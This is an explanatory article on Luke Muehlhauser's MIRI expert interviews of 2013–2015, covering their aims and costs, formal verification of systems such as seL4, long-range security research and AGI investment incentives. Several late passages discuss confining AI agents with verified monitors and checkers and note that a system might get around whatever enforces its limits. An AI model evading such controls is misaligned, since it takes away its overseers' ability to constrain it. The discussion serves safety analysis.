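# Luke Muehlhauser's expert interviews for MIRI, 2013–2015

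## What were the interviews, and why did MIRI run them?

Between July 2013 and 2015, Luke Muehlhauser, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), interviewed about seventy researchers in writing and published the exchanges on the institute's blog. MIRI is a nonprofit concerned with the risks of smarter-than-human AI. Most of the researchers worked on other things, such as proving programs correct, designing computer chips, comparing the brains of different species, planning for biological attacks or studying the foundations of quantum mechanics. Muehlhauser asked them about their own subjects, looking for what MIRI could use.

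MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. That year, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it turned from public outreach to technical research. Muehlhauser, who had led it since 2011, described its new purpose in MIRI's review of 2014 as helping to create a field of research on how to get good outcomes from future AI agents with very general abilities, including the ability to improve themselves. An AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at about human level or above is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Other organisations, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, took on more of the public outreach, coalition building and contact with policymakers. MIRI kept the job of defining open technical problems and making progress on them, but it was short of people to do it, with one full-time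 technical researcher at the start of 2014.

Muehlhauser counted the interviews as strategic and expository research, and rarely separated the two. *Strategic research* was work on how the future is likely to unfold and what people can do now to improve it. *Expository research* meant writing up clearly what MIRI or its collaborators had already worked out. He used a third term, *Friendly AI research*, for technical work on designing a self-improving AI with humane values.

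### Forerunner and format

Muehlhauser had interviewed people before the MIRI series. When he appeared on the podcast Singularity 1 on 1, its host introduced him as the host of a popular podcast, *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot*. In 2012 he began a series of interviews about AGI on LessWrong, a discussion forum close to MIRI. The wiki page *Muehlhauser Interview Series On AGI* (2012), which he edited under the username lukeprog, lists interviews with only Ben Goertzel (in two parts), Pei Wang and Bill Hibbard, all of whom already took human-level AI seriously. Goertzel and Hibbard later returned as guests in the MIRI series, but most of its other guests came from fields much further from AGI.

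Muehlhauser usually starts an interview from something the guest has written. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (2014), he opens by quoting a paper that Fisher, a computer scientist at Liverpool, had published with colleagues the year before. He opens *Ruediger Schack on quantum Bayesianism* similarly, with a paper that introduces an interpretation of quantum theory Schack had helped to invent. Occasionally he worked from private correspondence. Armando Tacchella, an engineer at the University of Genoa, had written to him before the interview that he doubted that strongly autonomous robots would appear until someone could show convincingly that they were harmless. In *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems* (2014), Muehlhauser quotes the message and asks a question based on it.

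Muehlhauser's follow-up questions could be very short. In *John Fox on AI safety* he asks Fox, who built AI software for medicine, whether it had been straightforward to deal with safety and ethics in practice. Fox says it had not. He had tried to build ethical principles and active safety management into commercial products, with too little success, and this seriously concerned him. Guests who write their answers have time to think and look things up, which suits technical material, but they are harder to press. A conversation that starts from a guest's own paper also begins with the material the guest can best defend.

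### Five aims

Muehlhauser gave his reasons in February 2014, in MIRI's review of its 2013 strategic and expository research. He spoke for himself, since the staff had varying opinions about the value of such work. The five aims he listed covered papers and blog posts as well as interviews.

His first reason was to test MIRI's assumptions and understand the views of people who disagreed, or might disagree, with it. His example was the interview with Greg Morrisett, a Harvard computer scientist who spoke about secure and reliable systems. His second reason was to learn facts that could inform strategy. His examples were the interviews with Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, a computer architect at Georgia Tech, and Josef Urban, a researcher in Nijmegen who combined machine learning with automated reasoning. Esmaeilzadeh spoke about "dark silicon", the part of a chip that has to stay switched off because powering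 the whole chip at once would produce too much heat. Dark silicon affects how long computers will keep getting faster, which matters for forecasts of AI.

A third aim was to make it easier for other researchers to contribute, by doing some initial work on an important question or explaining how someone could study it. His examples were all written studies. One was *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, which laid the groundwork for Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, although MIRI still had to commission Grace's paper. The fourth aim was to build relationships with researchers who might one day contribute, and he wrote only that many of the interviews were examples. The last aim was to explain small parts of MIRI's view of AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). The interview with the philosopher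 Nick Beckstead, for example, did this for the importance of the far future.

These aims are in tension, because a guest who helps to explain MIRI's view is a poor test of it. The series began with people who were already close to the institute's concerns. The first guest, the economist James Miller, had written the book *Singularity Rising*. Roman Yampolskiy, the second, co-wrote a survey of catastrophic AGI risk that MIRI published in 2013, and Benja Fallenstein, the fourth, co-wrote a MIRI paper on predicting AGI. The fifth, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had published a critique of MIRI, but Muehlhauser interviewed him about how to make research analyses transparent to readers. Morrisett's interview, the example for the first aim, was the fourteenth of that year's sixteen.

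Muehlhauser also didn't expect any one conversation to settle much. He wrote that strong evidence about the long-term future of AI was hard to find without a lot of work, and that it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to produce "a 2:1 Bayesian update" on a question that mattered to strategy. Evidence of that strength is twice as likely if one answer is true as if the other is, so it would move someone who thought the two equally probable to about 67% confidence in the favoured one. He responded by getting more researchers involved. He also thought it worth learning about relevant fields without aiming for a particular update, because this would probably improve one's intuitions. Interviews were an inexpensive way to do both.

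### What they cost, and how many there were

Each interview took only a few hours of staff time. A typical short analysis post on MIRI's blog took 5 to 25 person-hours, and a typical in-depth one took 10 to 60. At those rates, the 14 short posts MIRI published in 2013 would have taken 70 to 350 hours in total, and the 9 in-depth posts 90 to 540. All 16 interviews together would have taken 64 hours, assuming four hours each.

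The comparison makes the interviews look slightly more efficient than they were, because it leaves out the time of the guests, who wrote most of the words. The shortest analysis posts took about as much time as an interview. An analysis post also takes up a question that MIRI chose, whereas an interview depends on what the guest has something to say about. The hours measure only the time spent, not the benefits. Muehlhauser had no quantitative measure of those and relied on his own impressions and on conversations with a few people who followed the work. He concluded only that interviews were a highly efficient way to achieve *some* of his aims.

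That was enough for Muehlhauser to plan many more interviews. The 16 interviews from 2013 came out between 1 July and 30 December, or 2.66 a month, and he set a target of at least four a month for 2014. MIRI published 54 that year, an average of 4.5 a month. The pace was about double that in the spring, when one issue of Muehlhauser's newsletter listed nine new interviews and MIRI (2014) announced nine more on 10 April. Nearly all the interviews published in 2014 had begun in 2013 or early 2014, however, because MIRI gave interviews lower priority from the middle of the year.

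MIRI's own counts for 2013 and 2014 give a firm total of 70 interviews. There is no official count for 2015. MIRI's blog archive lists two more interviews after the last one from autumn 2014, one with Matthias Troyer, a computational physicist at ETH Zürich, and one with Hibbard. The listing gives no dates, but their position makes 2015 likely, and they would bring the total to 72.

The blog's "Conversations" category contains more posts than there were expert interviews because MIRI also filed other material there. This includes two very short interviews with Yudkowsky, which Muehlhauser left out of his sixteen, and records of meetings about MIRI's strategy. For instance, MIRI published transcripts of its meetings with members of the effective altruism movement in October 2013 and with Karnofsky in January 2014. These meetings do not belong among the expert interviews because they were discussions,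 with MIRI staff taking part, of what MIRI should do.

Muehlhauser left MIRI soon after the series ended. He wrote in its June 2015 newsletter that he was taking a research position at GiveWell. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, succeeded him on 1 June. Muehlhauser went on to work for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

### Who took part

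The table sorts 59 of the interviews by the guest's main field. It includes all 16 from 2013, 41 of the 54 from 2014, and the two later ones. Several guests could fit in more than one row, and adding the remaining 13 interviews could change the proportions somewhat.

| Field | Interviews | Among the guests |
|---|---|---|
| Software verification, system safety and control | 17 | Gerwin Klein, Kathleen Fisher, André Platzer |
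| AI and robotics | 15 | Ben Goertzel, Toby Walsh, Milind Tambe |
| Mathematics, physics and theoretical computer science | 9 | John Baez, Max Tegmark, Ronald de Wolf |
| Economics, philosophy, forecasting and philanthropy | 7 | Robin Hanson, Nick Beckstead, Anders Sandberg |
| Biology, neuroscience and biosecurity | 6 | Suzana Herculano-Houzel, Randal Koene, Markus Schmidt |
| Computer security | 3 | Roger Schell, Jonathan Millen, Allan Friedman |
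| Computer hardware | 2 | Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, Michael Frank |

Artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI models, are nearly absent from the interviews. Judging by the interview titles and MIRI's printed biographies, only one of the 59 guests, Tacchella, had researched them. He looked for ways to check a trained network and to repair it by further training if the check found a fault. The AI researchers in the second row came mostly from other traditions. The 2013 guests included Paul Rosenbloom, who designs cognitive architectures (fixed overall plans for a mind, to which knowledge and skills are then added), and Laurent Orseau, who spoke about AGI. Urban's interview discussed machine learning as a tool for proving theorems. This selection was less odd in 2013 than it looks now, but it limits how useful the interviews are to anyone working on current systems.

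MIRI interviewed some experts because their fields had a problem that resembled its own. When it published the interview with Allan Friedman, co-author of a book on cybersecurity and cyberwar, MIRI (2014) explained that the regulatory and social issues around cyberwar might overlap substantially with future ones. MIRI probably had the same reason for interviewing Randall Larsen and Lynne Kidder about how the United States would respond to a biological attack, and Schmidt about the risks of new biotechnologies.

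The conversation with Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist and then an associate professor at MIT, is at the other end of the range. Its subject was progress in philosophy, which was closely related to MIRI's technical work. Muehlhauser described Friendly AI research as sharpening philosophical problems into mathematical ones, and then developing those into engineering problems. *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, a post he published that autumn, uses the example of the old question of how anyone can learn what causes what. Some philosophers had thought it unanswerable, or answerable only by experiment, while others kept working on it. If philosophical problems can generally be developed in this way, someone who works in both philosophy and mathematics is a natural person to ask about it. Muehlhauser also cited the interview as an example of research that doubled as general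 outreach, since it was one of the most widely read things MIRI published that year.

The largest group of interviewees worked on software and machines that must not fail. Many of them practised *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the proof, that a system meets a written specification. Others built or studied *high-assurance systems*, which are designed so that there is strong evidence they are safe or secure. Kathleen Fisher ran research programmes at DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2014 MIRI interviewed Johann Schumann, who worked on robust software at NASA, and Aaron Tomb, who developed software analysis tools at the company Galois (MIRI, 2014). John Ridgway had spent 28 years as a software engineer on transport systems.

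Muehlhauser had been writing about the interviews' subject himself. His 2013 blog posts include one arguing that mathematical proofs improve safety and security without guaranteeing them, and another on *transparency* in safety-critical systems, meaning how well human engineers can understand why a system behaves as it does. MIRI hoped one day to show that a self-improving AI was safe, so it had good reason to ask how engineers did this for aircraft, trains and operating systems, and how far their methods could extend.

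## What did the interviewees say about making complex systems safe?

### Can safety be added afterwards?

MIRI based its technical work on the assumption that a safe AI would have to be designed for safety from the start. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he knew of no technique for giving humane values to a powerful AI "built of arbitrary stuff". He thought such a technique might exist, but he wasn't counting on it. Muehlhauser offered autopilot software as an imperfect analogy for designing in safety from the start. In the interviews, he could ask people who built such systems.

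Gerwin Klein had led the Australian team that in 2009 proved the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Muehlhauser asked him whether anyone was likely to do the same for a similarly complex program not designed for verification. Klein thought it possible but much more expensive, and unlikely for the time being, though better techniques might change that in another five to ten years. Even then, he doubted that it was desirable. He had heard it called "post-mortem verification" and agreed with the sentiment, because a team that finds a serious fault in a finished system may be able to do little about it. In his experience, teams that plan for verification prefer designs in which it is obvious why the system works, which makes the proof cheaper and often the design better.

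Benjamin Pierce, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had learned the same lesson from a much more ordinary program, Unison, which he helped write to keep two copies of the same files synchronised. In *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures*, Muehlhauser asked him whether developers could optimise a complex system for performance first and patch it for safety and security later. Pierce answered that his earlier synchronisers had all gone wrong in unusual cases, so he and his colleagues began Unison with a short, precise specification. It required that, at the end of a run, every part of the file system either match the other copy or be exactly as it was at the start.

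This condition is harder to meet than it sounds. A synchroniser can stop at any time, because the user kills it, the network drops or one of the computers restarts, so the condition has to hold at every moment of the run. The program therefore has to keep data in temporary locations until it can move it into place in a single step, and many parts of the code need extra work of this sort, often for subtle reasons. The programmers had the specification in front of them and did this work as they went. Pierce thought that going back later to find all the places that needed it would have been nearly impossible.

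Pierce also polled some friends in his field. Most replied, as he had expected, that making a complex system really secure after the fact is basically impossible. A few suggested possible exceptions, including the web server Apache and SELinux, an extension of Linux that enforces central rules about what each program may access. Pierce discussed only SELinux. Its developers had not tried to make the Linux kernel itself more trustworthy, so it gives no extra protection against attacks on kernel flaws. He had heard, however, that it could protect web applications very well against attacks through web requests.

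Greg Morrisett agreed with the majority. Muehlhauser quotes him in MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) as thinking that redesigning and recoding a system will almost always improve its security more than adding something to the existing system. Muehlhauser counted this as weak confirmation of MIRI's assumptions. However, Morrisett's and Pierce's views were not independent. Both worked on SAFE, a project to design secure hardware and software from scratch, and people who choose that approach are likely to think poorly of patching. *SAFE*, a paper the two men wrote with Chiricescu, DeHon and others, calls conventional platforms "inherently vulnerable".

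Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter is a better counterexample than SELinux, and it uses Klein's kernel, seL4. It was one of the vehicles in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme Kathleen Fisher created at DARPA to develop ways of building computer-controlled machines that are "functionally correct" and have appropriate safety and security properties (UMBC, *Your car can probably be hacked*). In an interview with Iskander (2018), *Professor Kathleen Fisher*, she traced the idea to seL4 and to a C compiler associated with the proof assistant Coq. The helicopter already had its own software, and Fisher (2022), in *Resilient, adaptable, and secure systems*, describes how engineers inserted seL4 underneath the mission computer's software and replaced the elements most critical to security. Her diagram shows Linux still running, but in a virtual machine on top of the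 verified kernel.

The engineers did not need to prove anything about Linux, because the kernel confines it and a break-in there need not spread to the rest of the aircraft. Klein and Pierce could fairly reply that the components providing the assurance were new and designed for the purpose. Still, the claim that security is impossible to add needs qualifying, since the helicopter shows that engineers can add a good deal of it to an existing machine if they can isolate the parts they do not trust.

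### How much is a proof worth?

A kernel has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can compromise everything else on the computer. Klein said seL4 had about 10,000 lines of C code, compared with a few million lines for Linux. seL4 provides only basic mechanisms, such as sharing the processor and memory among programs, passing messages between them and controlling what each may access. Device drivers, file systems and networking run outside it.

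Klein's team first proved, with a computer checking the proof, that the kernel's C code never does anything its written specification rules out. Years later the team proved that the specification enforces *integrity*, meaning that a program cannot change data it has no right to change, and confidentiality, which limits what a program can learn. The team didn't need to look at the C code again, because code that does only what the specification permits cannot violate integrity if nothing the specification permits does. Because the specification is much simpler than the code, the integrity proof took only a twentieth as much effort as the code proof.

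The team could save this effort only because it had already completed the more laborious proof. The shortcut also works only for properties that carry over from the specification to the code. Running time does not, so the team analyzed it separately, using the compiled program. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, the proofs have grown to nearly a million lines, or roughly a hundred for each line of C, although they cover several properties and several types of processor. They still depend on assumptions about hardware. For example, processors store recent translations of memory addresses in a cache that the kernel has to manage, and Trustworthy Systems lists including this cache in the proofs as an unsolved problem.

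The hardware in Pierce's SAFE project attaches a tag to each piece of data and combines the tags at every instruction to control where information flows. His team had hoped to verify the running code of its operating system, as Klein's team had done, but the code was too big and changed too fast for a small group. Instead, the team proved for a simplified version of the hardware that a program's secret inputs cannot influence its public outputs. It tested larger parts of the system against their specifications, using many random inputs.

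Muehlhauser asked how much confidence this gave, preferably in betting odds, and said a gut guess would do. Pierce replied with a rough security scale on which a well-engineered system that has seen real use but no verification scores 1, and a fully verified operating system scores 8. He gave a finished version of SAFE perhaps a 4, though only an incomplete prototype existed at the time. The scale stops at 8 because every proof rests on assumptions that can fail. A proof may assume that the processor works correctly, but an attacker with physical access could make it malfunction with a hair dryer. A higher score would require some assurance that the damage stays limited even then. SAFE's designers therefore tried to make the all-powerful part of the software significantly smaller than a microkernel. The scores have no unit, so they are useful mainly for ranking systems.

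Some people had told Muehlhauser that verification adds little security, because so many problems come from vulnerabilities that nobody understood well enough to put in the specification. Pierce conceded that a proof does not remove these. He would still bet quite a bit of money on the verified system, because writing a formal specification forces someone to think carefully about at least some of the properties the system needs. Doing the proof then helps expose errors in the specification, which needs debugging as much as the program does. This is a better defence of specifications than of complete proofs, since Pierce himself said that random testing against a specification gives a large part of the benefit for relatively little effort.

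Johann Schumann, at NASA, had less confidence in specifications. In *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems*, Muehlhauser asked him about a system that generates aerospace software together with a proof that the software is safe. The program generator and the theorem prover were too large to verify, so Schumann's team treated both as untrusted and used a small checker to examine every result. He compared this to factorising a large number, where finding the prime factors is hard but anyone can check them by multiplying. The checker could not check the safety policy or the description of the domain, which were both written as logical formulas. In Schumann's experience, a formula longer than five lines very probably contains a bug. He expected the specification of any reasonably complex program to have at least as many bugs as the code.

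A specification can also leave out the people who use the system. Researchers had formally analysed TCAS, which warns airline pilots of an imminent collision, but in the mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany, the pilots received conflicting messages from TCAS and understaffed air traffic control. In *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Platzer, whose verification tool has been applied to the European Train Control System, draws a distinction that covers such cases, between "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?". Formal verification addresses only the first question, whether the system was built to its specification.

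An unnamed figure in computer security had raised a more basic doubt, telling Muehlhauser that she knew of no careful experiment showing that verification catches bugs that testing would probably miss. He put this to Jonathan Millen, who had spent most of his career on computer security at the research organisation MITRE. Millen thought it unfair to demand such an experiment, because developers build so few security kernels that no experiment on them could give statistically significant results. He pointed instead to processor design, where companies routinely use model checking, an automated method for determining whether a design can ever reach a forbidden state. Schumann did not know of any such experiment either, and thought an unbiased one would be very hard to carry out.

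Millen's reply explains why the evidence is missing but doesn't supply any. Companies such as Intel use model checking, which is good evidence that verification pays for chips, where mistakes are very expensive. Muehlhauser noted in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) that a single arithmetic bug had cost Intel $500 million. But most software is much cheaper to correct after release. Millen also recalled a classroom study in which David Parnas, a pioneer of formal specification, gave several groups the same specification and found that they implemented it in very different ways. Researchers could compare testing and verification in a similar way, using small programs instead of kernels, although the results might not apply to large programs.

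Klein used an approach from the computer scientist John Rushby to judge where verification is worthwhile. Verification raises the probability that a system is free of design faults, but it does not reduce uncertainty in the world around it. It is most useful where engineers can state the requirements precisely. If the surroundings are so random that even the best possible system would be right only half the time, there may be little point in proving the system correct. This is a problem for robots, which have to work in surroundings their designers cannot fully describe.

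### Do these methods extend to autonomous systems?

Muehlhauser had written the MIRI post on transparency to set out a common view of AI reliability and then question it. On this view, testing a system from outside gives some confidence, but engineers who can understand how it works can also use methods such as formal verification. Many of the most powerful AI methods, however, were among the least transparent. A neural network's behaviour depends on numerical weights, and developers who inspected these learned little about why it produced a particular result. Logic-based systems had explicit rules but fewer applications. This suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways to make opaque ones more transparent, work now called interpretability. But Muehlhauser was not sure that logic would keep its advantage. A system of 200 rules might be easier to understand than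 a probabilistic network of 200 nodes, but he did not know whether this would still be true with 100,000 of each.

Muehlhauser put the question to Klein and Michael Fisher. Klein expected transparency to fall as complexity grew, and recommended dividing systems into parts with few connections. For example, to ensure that no other program can overwrite a device's log file, engineers could try to prove this for every program that writes files, or they could put a small filter in front of the file system to block such requests and verify only the filter. Fisher thought that high-level rules would stay fairly transparent even in large numbers, but that the methods of proof scaled badly, so he wanted to keep the part that needed proof as small as possible.

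Fisher described to Muehlhauser a design with a *rational agent* at the top, meaning a decision-maker with explicit reasons for its choices, written as rules about beliefs, desires and intentions. The layers below can be opaque. Planning modules produce options and the agent chooses among them, so engineers can verify the choices without handling every possible state of the whole system. Fisher hoped this would reduce 100,000 nodes to 1,000 rules, or even 100. He also thought a logical agent could still be at the top decades later, in systems approaching human-like general reasoning.

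His group was still some way from verifying realistic requirements. For example, one might want at least an 80% probability that a robot will believe someone has made a request and then intend to reply within 30 seconds. This requirement combines probability, time, belief and intention, and researchers had not studied such combinations in much detail. A proof about the agent also does not guarantee that its information is correct. If a vision module wrongly reports that the road is clear, a fully verified agent may still choose to drive on.

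Klein described to Muehlhauser the *simplex* architecture, which HACMS was investigating for autonomous vehicles. A complex controller normally operates the vehicle, while a simpler one, which engineers can verify to a high level of assurance, monitors whether the vehicle is still within safe limits. If a defect, fault or attack causes trouble, the simple controller takes over and puts the vehicle into a safe mode. For example, an aircraft might fly home or land in a free spot. Klein said this would not work for everything but was a good first step.

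Klein argued that if a system can behave in truly unexpected ways, then by definition nobody can verify that it is safe, because nobody knows what it will do. He thought people would have to deal with it more as they deal with other people than as they deal with machines. As a general argument, this goes too far. A chess program's authors can prove that it will never make an illegal move, even if every move it makes surprises them. The simplex design also relies on this fact, since its safety controller does not have to predict what the complex controller will do. Klein's conclusion does hold when nobody can state the safe limits in advance, or when the system can get around whatever enforces them.

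The designs best fit today's large neural networks as safeguards around the network. An AI agent can work in an isolated environment where a small verified component blocks actions it has no permission to take, much as seL4 confines Linux on the helicopter. Schumann's arrangement also fits, with a language model as the untrusted generator. It does not matter how the model finds a program and a proof, provided that a trustworthy checker accepts the proof and the specification is right.

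The designs are hard to apply to the inside of a language model. It has no separate layer of readable rules that makes its decisions, so there is no small agent of Fisher's kind to verify. Many of its outputs also have no clear safe limits. An engineer can specify a minimum altitude but can't specify what counts as misleading advice in the same way. Klein considered autonomous programs that do their own reasoning closer to science fiction than reality, but AI agents now reason through long tasks. Their developers usually train a model for general ability first and good behaviour afterwards, which is much closer to the approach Yudkowsky wasn't counting on than to how seL4 was built.

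### AI-assisted verification

MIRI published its interview with Kathleen Fisher in January 2014, while she was managing HACMS. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Kathleen Fisher*, she left DARPA that year and returned in 2021. She later directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office. In 2023 DARPA gave HACMS an award for the most influential programme of the decade. Fisher then led a cybersecurity initiative at the research institute RAND. According to SXSW London's *Kathleen Fisher*, she has been chief executive of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency since February 2026.

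In late 2025 she discussed AI and formal verification with Byron Cook, who leads work on formal methods at Amazon, on *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, says the main expectation is that language models should write code with superhuman security within a generation or two. Society could then rewrite much of its software. Formal methods could help train such models, because a checker can test whether a program meets its specification, and the result can serve as the reward.

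The five to ten years that Klein estimated for verifying code not designed for verification ended around 2024. Labenz's forecast of a general rewrite is different, because a rewrite would replace the old code instead of proving it correct. Morrisett recommended replacing old code, and Klein named a similar route. His team had had some early success in generating code from specifications together with the proofs, and he thought this could make high-assurance systems dramatically cheaper if it worked on a larger scale. seL4 needed a lot of proof for little code, so this is more realistic now that AI systems write long computer-checked proofs in mathematics. But most software lacks the precise statement of what to prove that usually comes with a mathematical conjecture.

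Amazon's "automated reasoning checks" service tries to supply the missing statement for AI agents. It translates a policy in ordinary language, such as a company's staff handbook or a city's zoning laws, into variables and rules. Users run test cases and refine the rules, and the service then checks an agent's outputs against them. Labenz thought it was the strongest approach he had seen to constraining AI agents, though he acknowledged that the translation creates grey areas that do not arise when engineers verify explicitly written code.

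## What did they say about forecasting and about preparing decades ahead?

### Had anyone started early?

Researchers took decades to get from the first ideas about security kernels to a verified one such as seL4. MIRI thought its own problem might take similarly long, and Muehlhauser asked two veterans of computer security, Roger Schell and Jonathan Millen, in nearly the same words, whether they knew of anyone who had worried about a problem one or two decades away and started research on it anyway. One reason to start that early is that the solution may need a decade or two of "serial" work, in which each piece builds on the one before, and extra money at the last minute can't make up for a late start.

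*How effectively can we plan for future decades* (2013) describes MIRI's aim as doing research now to improve the odds of managing AI events at least a few decades away. The obvious objection is that nobody can know what to do so far in advance. Muehlhauser asked a researcher to develop that objection and guessed, in an email quoted in *Can we know what to do about AI?*, that many weak arguments and historical examples supported it.

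Jonah Sinick, who looked into historical cases for MIRI, found one in which good science did not lead to a good forecast. More than a century ago, Svante Arrhenius worked out how the Earth's temperature depends on carbon dioxide, and scientists still use his equation. But he badly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected the warming to do good. Anyone who had burned more fuel on his advice would probably have done harm.

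Muehlhauser had a possible example of preparing decades ahead from computer security, the *confinement problem*, which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles. Butler Lampson described it in 1973, and Muehlhauser believed that nobody detected such an attack until a decade or two later. In *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research*, Muehlhauser asked whether he had the history right. Schell, a retired Air Force colonel who had helped set up the National Security Agency's computer security centre, said he definitely did, but put the start of the work earlier.

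In the late 1960s, people usually secured a computer by "penetrate and patch", attacking it and repairing the holes they found. The failure of this approach helped prompt the Ware Report of 1970, which described how difficult the problem was but offered no solution. In 1972 the Anderson Panel defined the *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt to reach protected data, and planned a programme to develop and evaluate kernels based on it. The military already needed systems that could hold highly secret data while serving users who had no right to see it. Schell regarded this as essentially the confinement problem. By the time Lampson wrote about it, the kernel programme was well under way, and its planners expected it to take a decade or two.

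Schell's example shows that people can commit to a long research programme, but it is weaker evidence of foresight, because the planners had a present need and had watched the existing method fail. He also warned Muehlhauser not to expect many examples, and said that even the few he knew of were not notable for producing results that people used when the threat came. For example, the Multics operating system offered secure shared computing decades before there was a wide market for it. The industry later revived the idea as cloud computing, in Schell's view without much attention to security. Intel built Multics-like protections into its processors when transistors were scarce, but hardly any operating system used them fully. One that did was GEMSOS, whose security kernel Schell had designed.

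Millen was more doubtful. He told Muehlhauser that in computer security someone usually notices a weakness that already exists and is unsure how long an attacker will take to use it. Even the gap after Lampson's paper may be shorter than it looks, because owners may never notice a leak that leaves the original data in place, and victims who do notice tend to keep quiet. Millen knew of real attacks before 1999 only because a former chief scientist of the NSA's centre had mentioned them at a workshop, without giving details.

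Early warning doesn't guarantee a timely fix either. In 1985 Morris pointed out that an attacker could hijack an internet connection by exploiting the sequence numbers that keep its data in order. Mitnick did so in 1995, and Bellovin recommended changes to the standards a year later. Millen thought a widespread solution had only recently become feasible. Engineers had the basic knowledge early on, and the delay came from getting everyone to adopt a solution.

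Millen preferred general-purpose tools to long projects aimed at one threat, because such projects may produce inadequate results or a different threat may overtake them. He named verification tools, model checkers and encryption algorithms, which make later problems easier to solve whatever those problems turn out to be, and said they deserved decades of research. They also need upkeep, which funders tend to neglect in favour of urgent applications and new ideas. This advice was awkward for MIRI, whose research was for a specific kind of machine that did not yet exist.

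A later and wider search found little evidence against Millen's doubts. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) covers 20 possible cases of people tackling a problem a decade or more ahead, including preparations for solar storms and for quantum computers that could break today's encryption. The group found no clear example of someone preparing decades ahead for a severe and complex problem without wider scientific concern, similar experience to draw on or feedback along the way. Feedback was usually available, even where the researchers had expected none. A single researcher scored each case in about half an hour, so the scores are rough. The highest score went to the physicist Leo Szilard, whose work the group had studied earlier. Sinick had set aside Szilard's secret patent on the nuclear chain reaction because the danger seemed too obvious to count as a difficult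 prediction.

### Who pays for safety, and who pays for risk?

Muehlhauser suggested to Schell that researchers and funders avoid hard problems because work on easier ones is more likely to succeed. Schell's explanation was mostly financial. American executives earn less from an investment the longer it takes to pay off, so few companies will keep people working on a threat ten or twenty years away. He conceded that this applies to every field, and that some fields sustain long research efforts anyway. In computer security, he added, powerful groups might also not want the problem solved.

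Security companies earn much of their revenue from flaws in consumer products. Intelligence agencies can exploit the same flaws, so they have a reason to leave them unrepaired. Schell said that government bodies had also discouraged customers from buying highly secure commercial products by promising their own, which they never delivered. Export controls contributed to the cancellation of a secure system for running several virtual machines on one computer. Schell had spent years building and selling high-assurance products, and some of his evidence was anecdotal, so he may have overstated how much vested interests explain their poor sales. High cost and inconvenience would have put off many customers even if the government had done nothing. The slow progress itself is easier to document. In 2001 Schell published a list of six remaining hard problems, many of which had already appeared in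 a government standard more than 15 years earlier, and in 2014 he still thought the list was reasonable.

James Miller, an economist at Smith College, described the opposite incentive, to spend too much on something dangerous. In *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, Muehlhauser summarises the three outcomes Miller had considered for a company trying to build AGI. The company may fail, make its investors extremely rich, or produce a "Foom", an event such as a runaway increase in machine intelligence that makes money worthless and perhaps destroys humanity.

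Miller described how a company could become more attractive to selfish investors by making its failures catastrophic. Suppose a project has a one in ten chance of returning five dollars for every dollar invested and otherwise loses the money. The average return is 50 cents on the dollar, so sensible investors stay away. If the company changes its plan so that the chance of success is the same but every failure is a Foom, then in nine cases out of ten, people who didn't invest also lose everything. A selfish investor now cares only about the tenth case, where the investment returns five to one. Miller compared this to betting that an asteroid will miss the Earth, since nobody will be around to collect if it hits.

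Muehlhauser objected that investors can't stop an asteroid but can refuse to fund a dangerous project. Miller replied with the example of a mine that contains a precious metal and possibly a monster that would destroy civilisation. One investor's refusal almost certainly won't stop the mining, because others will pay for it, and even if this mine never opens, someone else will eventually dig there. A selfish investor would consider how much the investment changes the probability of disaster, and for most investors that change is close to zero.

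In a comment published with Miller's chapter, *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, the economist Robin Hanson said its assumptions were extreme. Miller had imagined one company building the whole system so quickly that nobody else could react. Hanson expected an industry in which many firms each add a small part. Miller accepted that the history of technology supported Hanson's view, and that his own analysis was worthless to anyone who thought a Foom unlikely enough. He still thought there was a significant chance of a Foom, in which an AGI would go from human level to far beyond it within days.

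Miller conceded more than he needed to. His asteroid argument depends on a Foom, but his mine argument requires only a harm that falls on everyone and investors who are each too small to prevent it. The mine argument works at least as well with several competing companies, which is how the AI industry has developed. It is weaker for a government or a very large investor whose money decides whether a project goes ahead. Miller gave no dates or probabilities, so his claims can't be scored as forecasts.

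### Dark silicon

Hadi Esmaeilzadeh did give numbers. For decades, when manufacturers shrank a transistor to about 70% of its former length and width, its area and power use both halved. They could put twice as many on a chip and run them 40% faster for the same total power. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers could still double the number of transistors, but each one's power use no longer fell as fast as its area.

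If each new generation of chips has twice as many transistors and each transistor uses 70% as much power as before, a fully active chip needs 40% more power. If designers cannot supply that extra power or remove the heat, they have to leave almost 30% of the chip off, and about half after two such generations. The industry responded by building chips with several simpler or slower processor cores instead of one very fast one. In *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013), Muehlhauser asked what this would achieve. Esmaeilzadeh's team expected performance to rise 7.9 times in ten years on very optimistic assumptions and 3.7 times on realistic ones, and only for programs that can divide their work among many cores. Both figures were far below the historical trend. He added that more than half of a chip might be dark in less than a decade, and that manufacturers might stop developing smaller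 transistors because doing so was no longer profitable.

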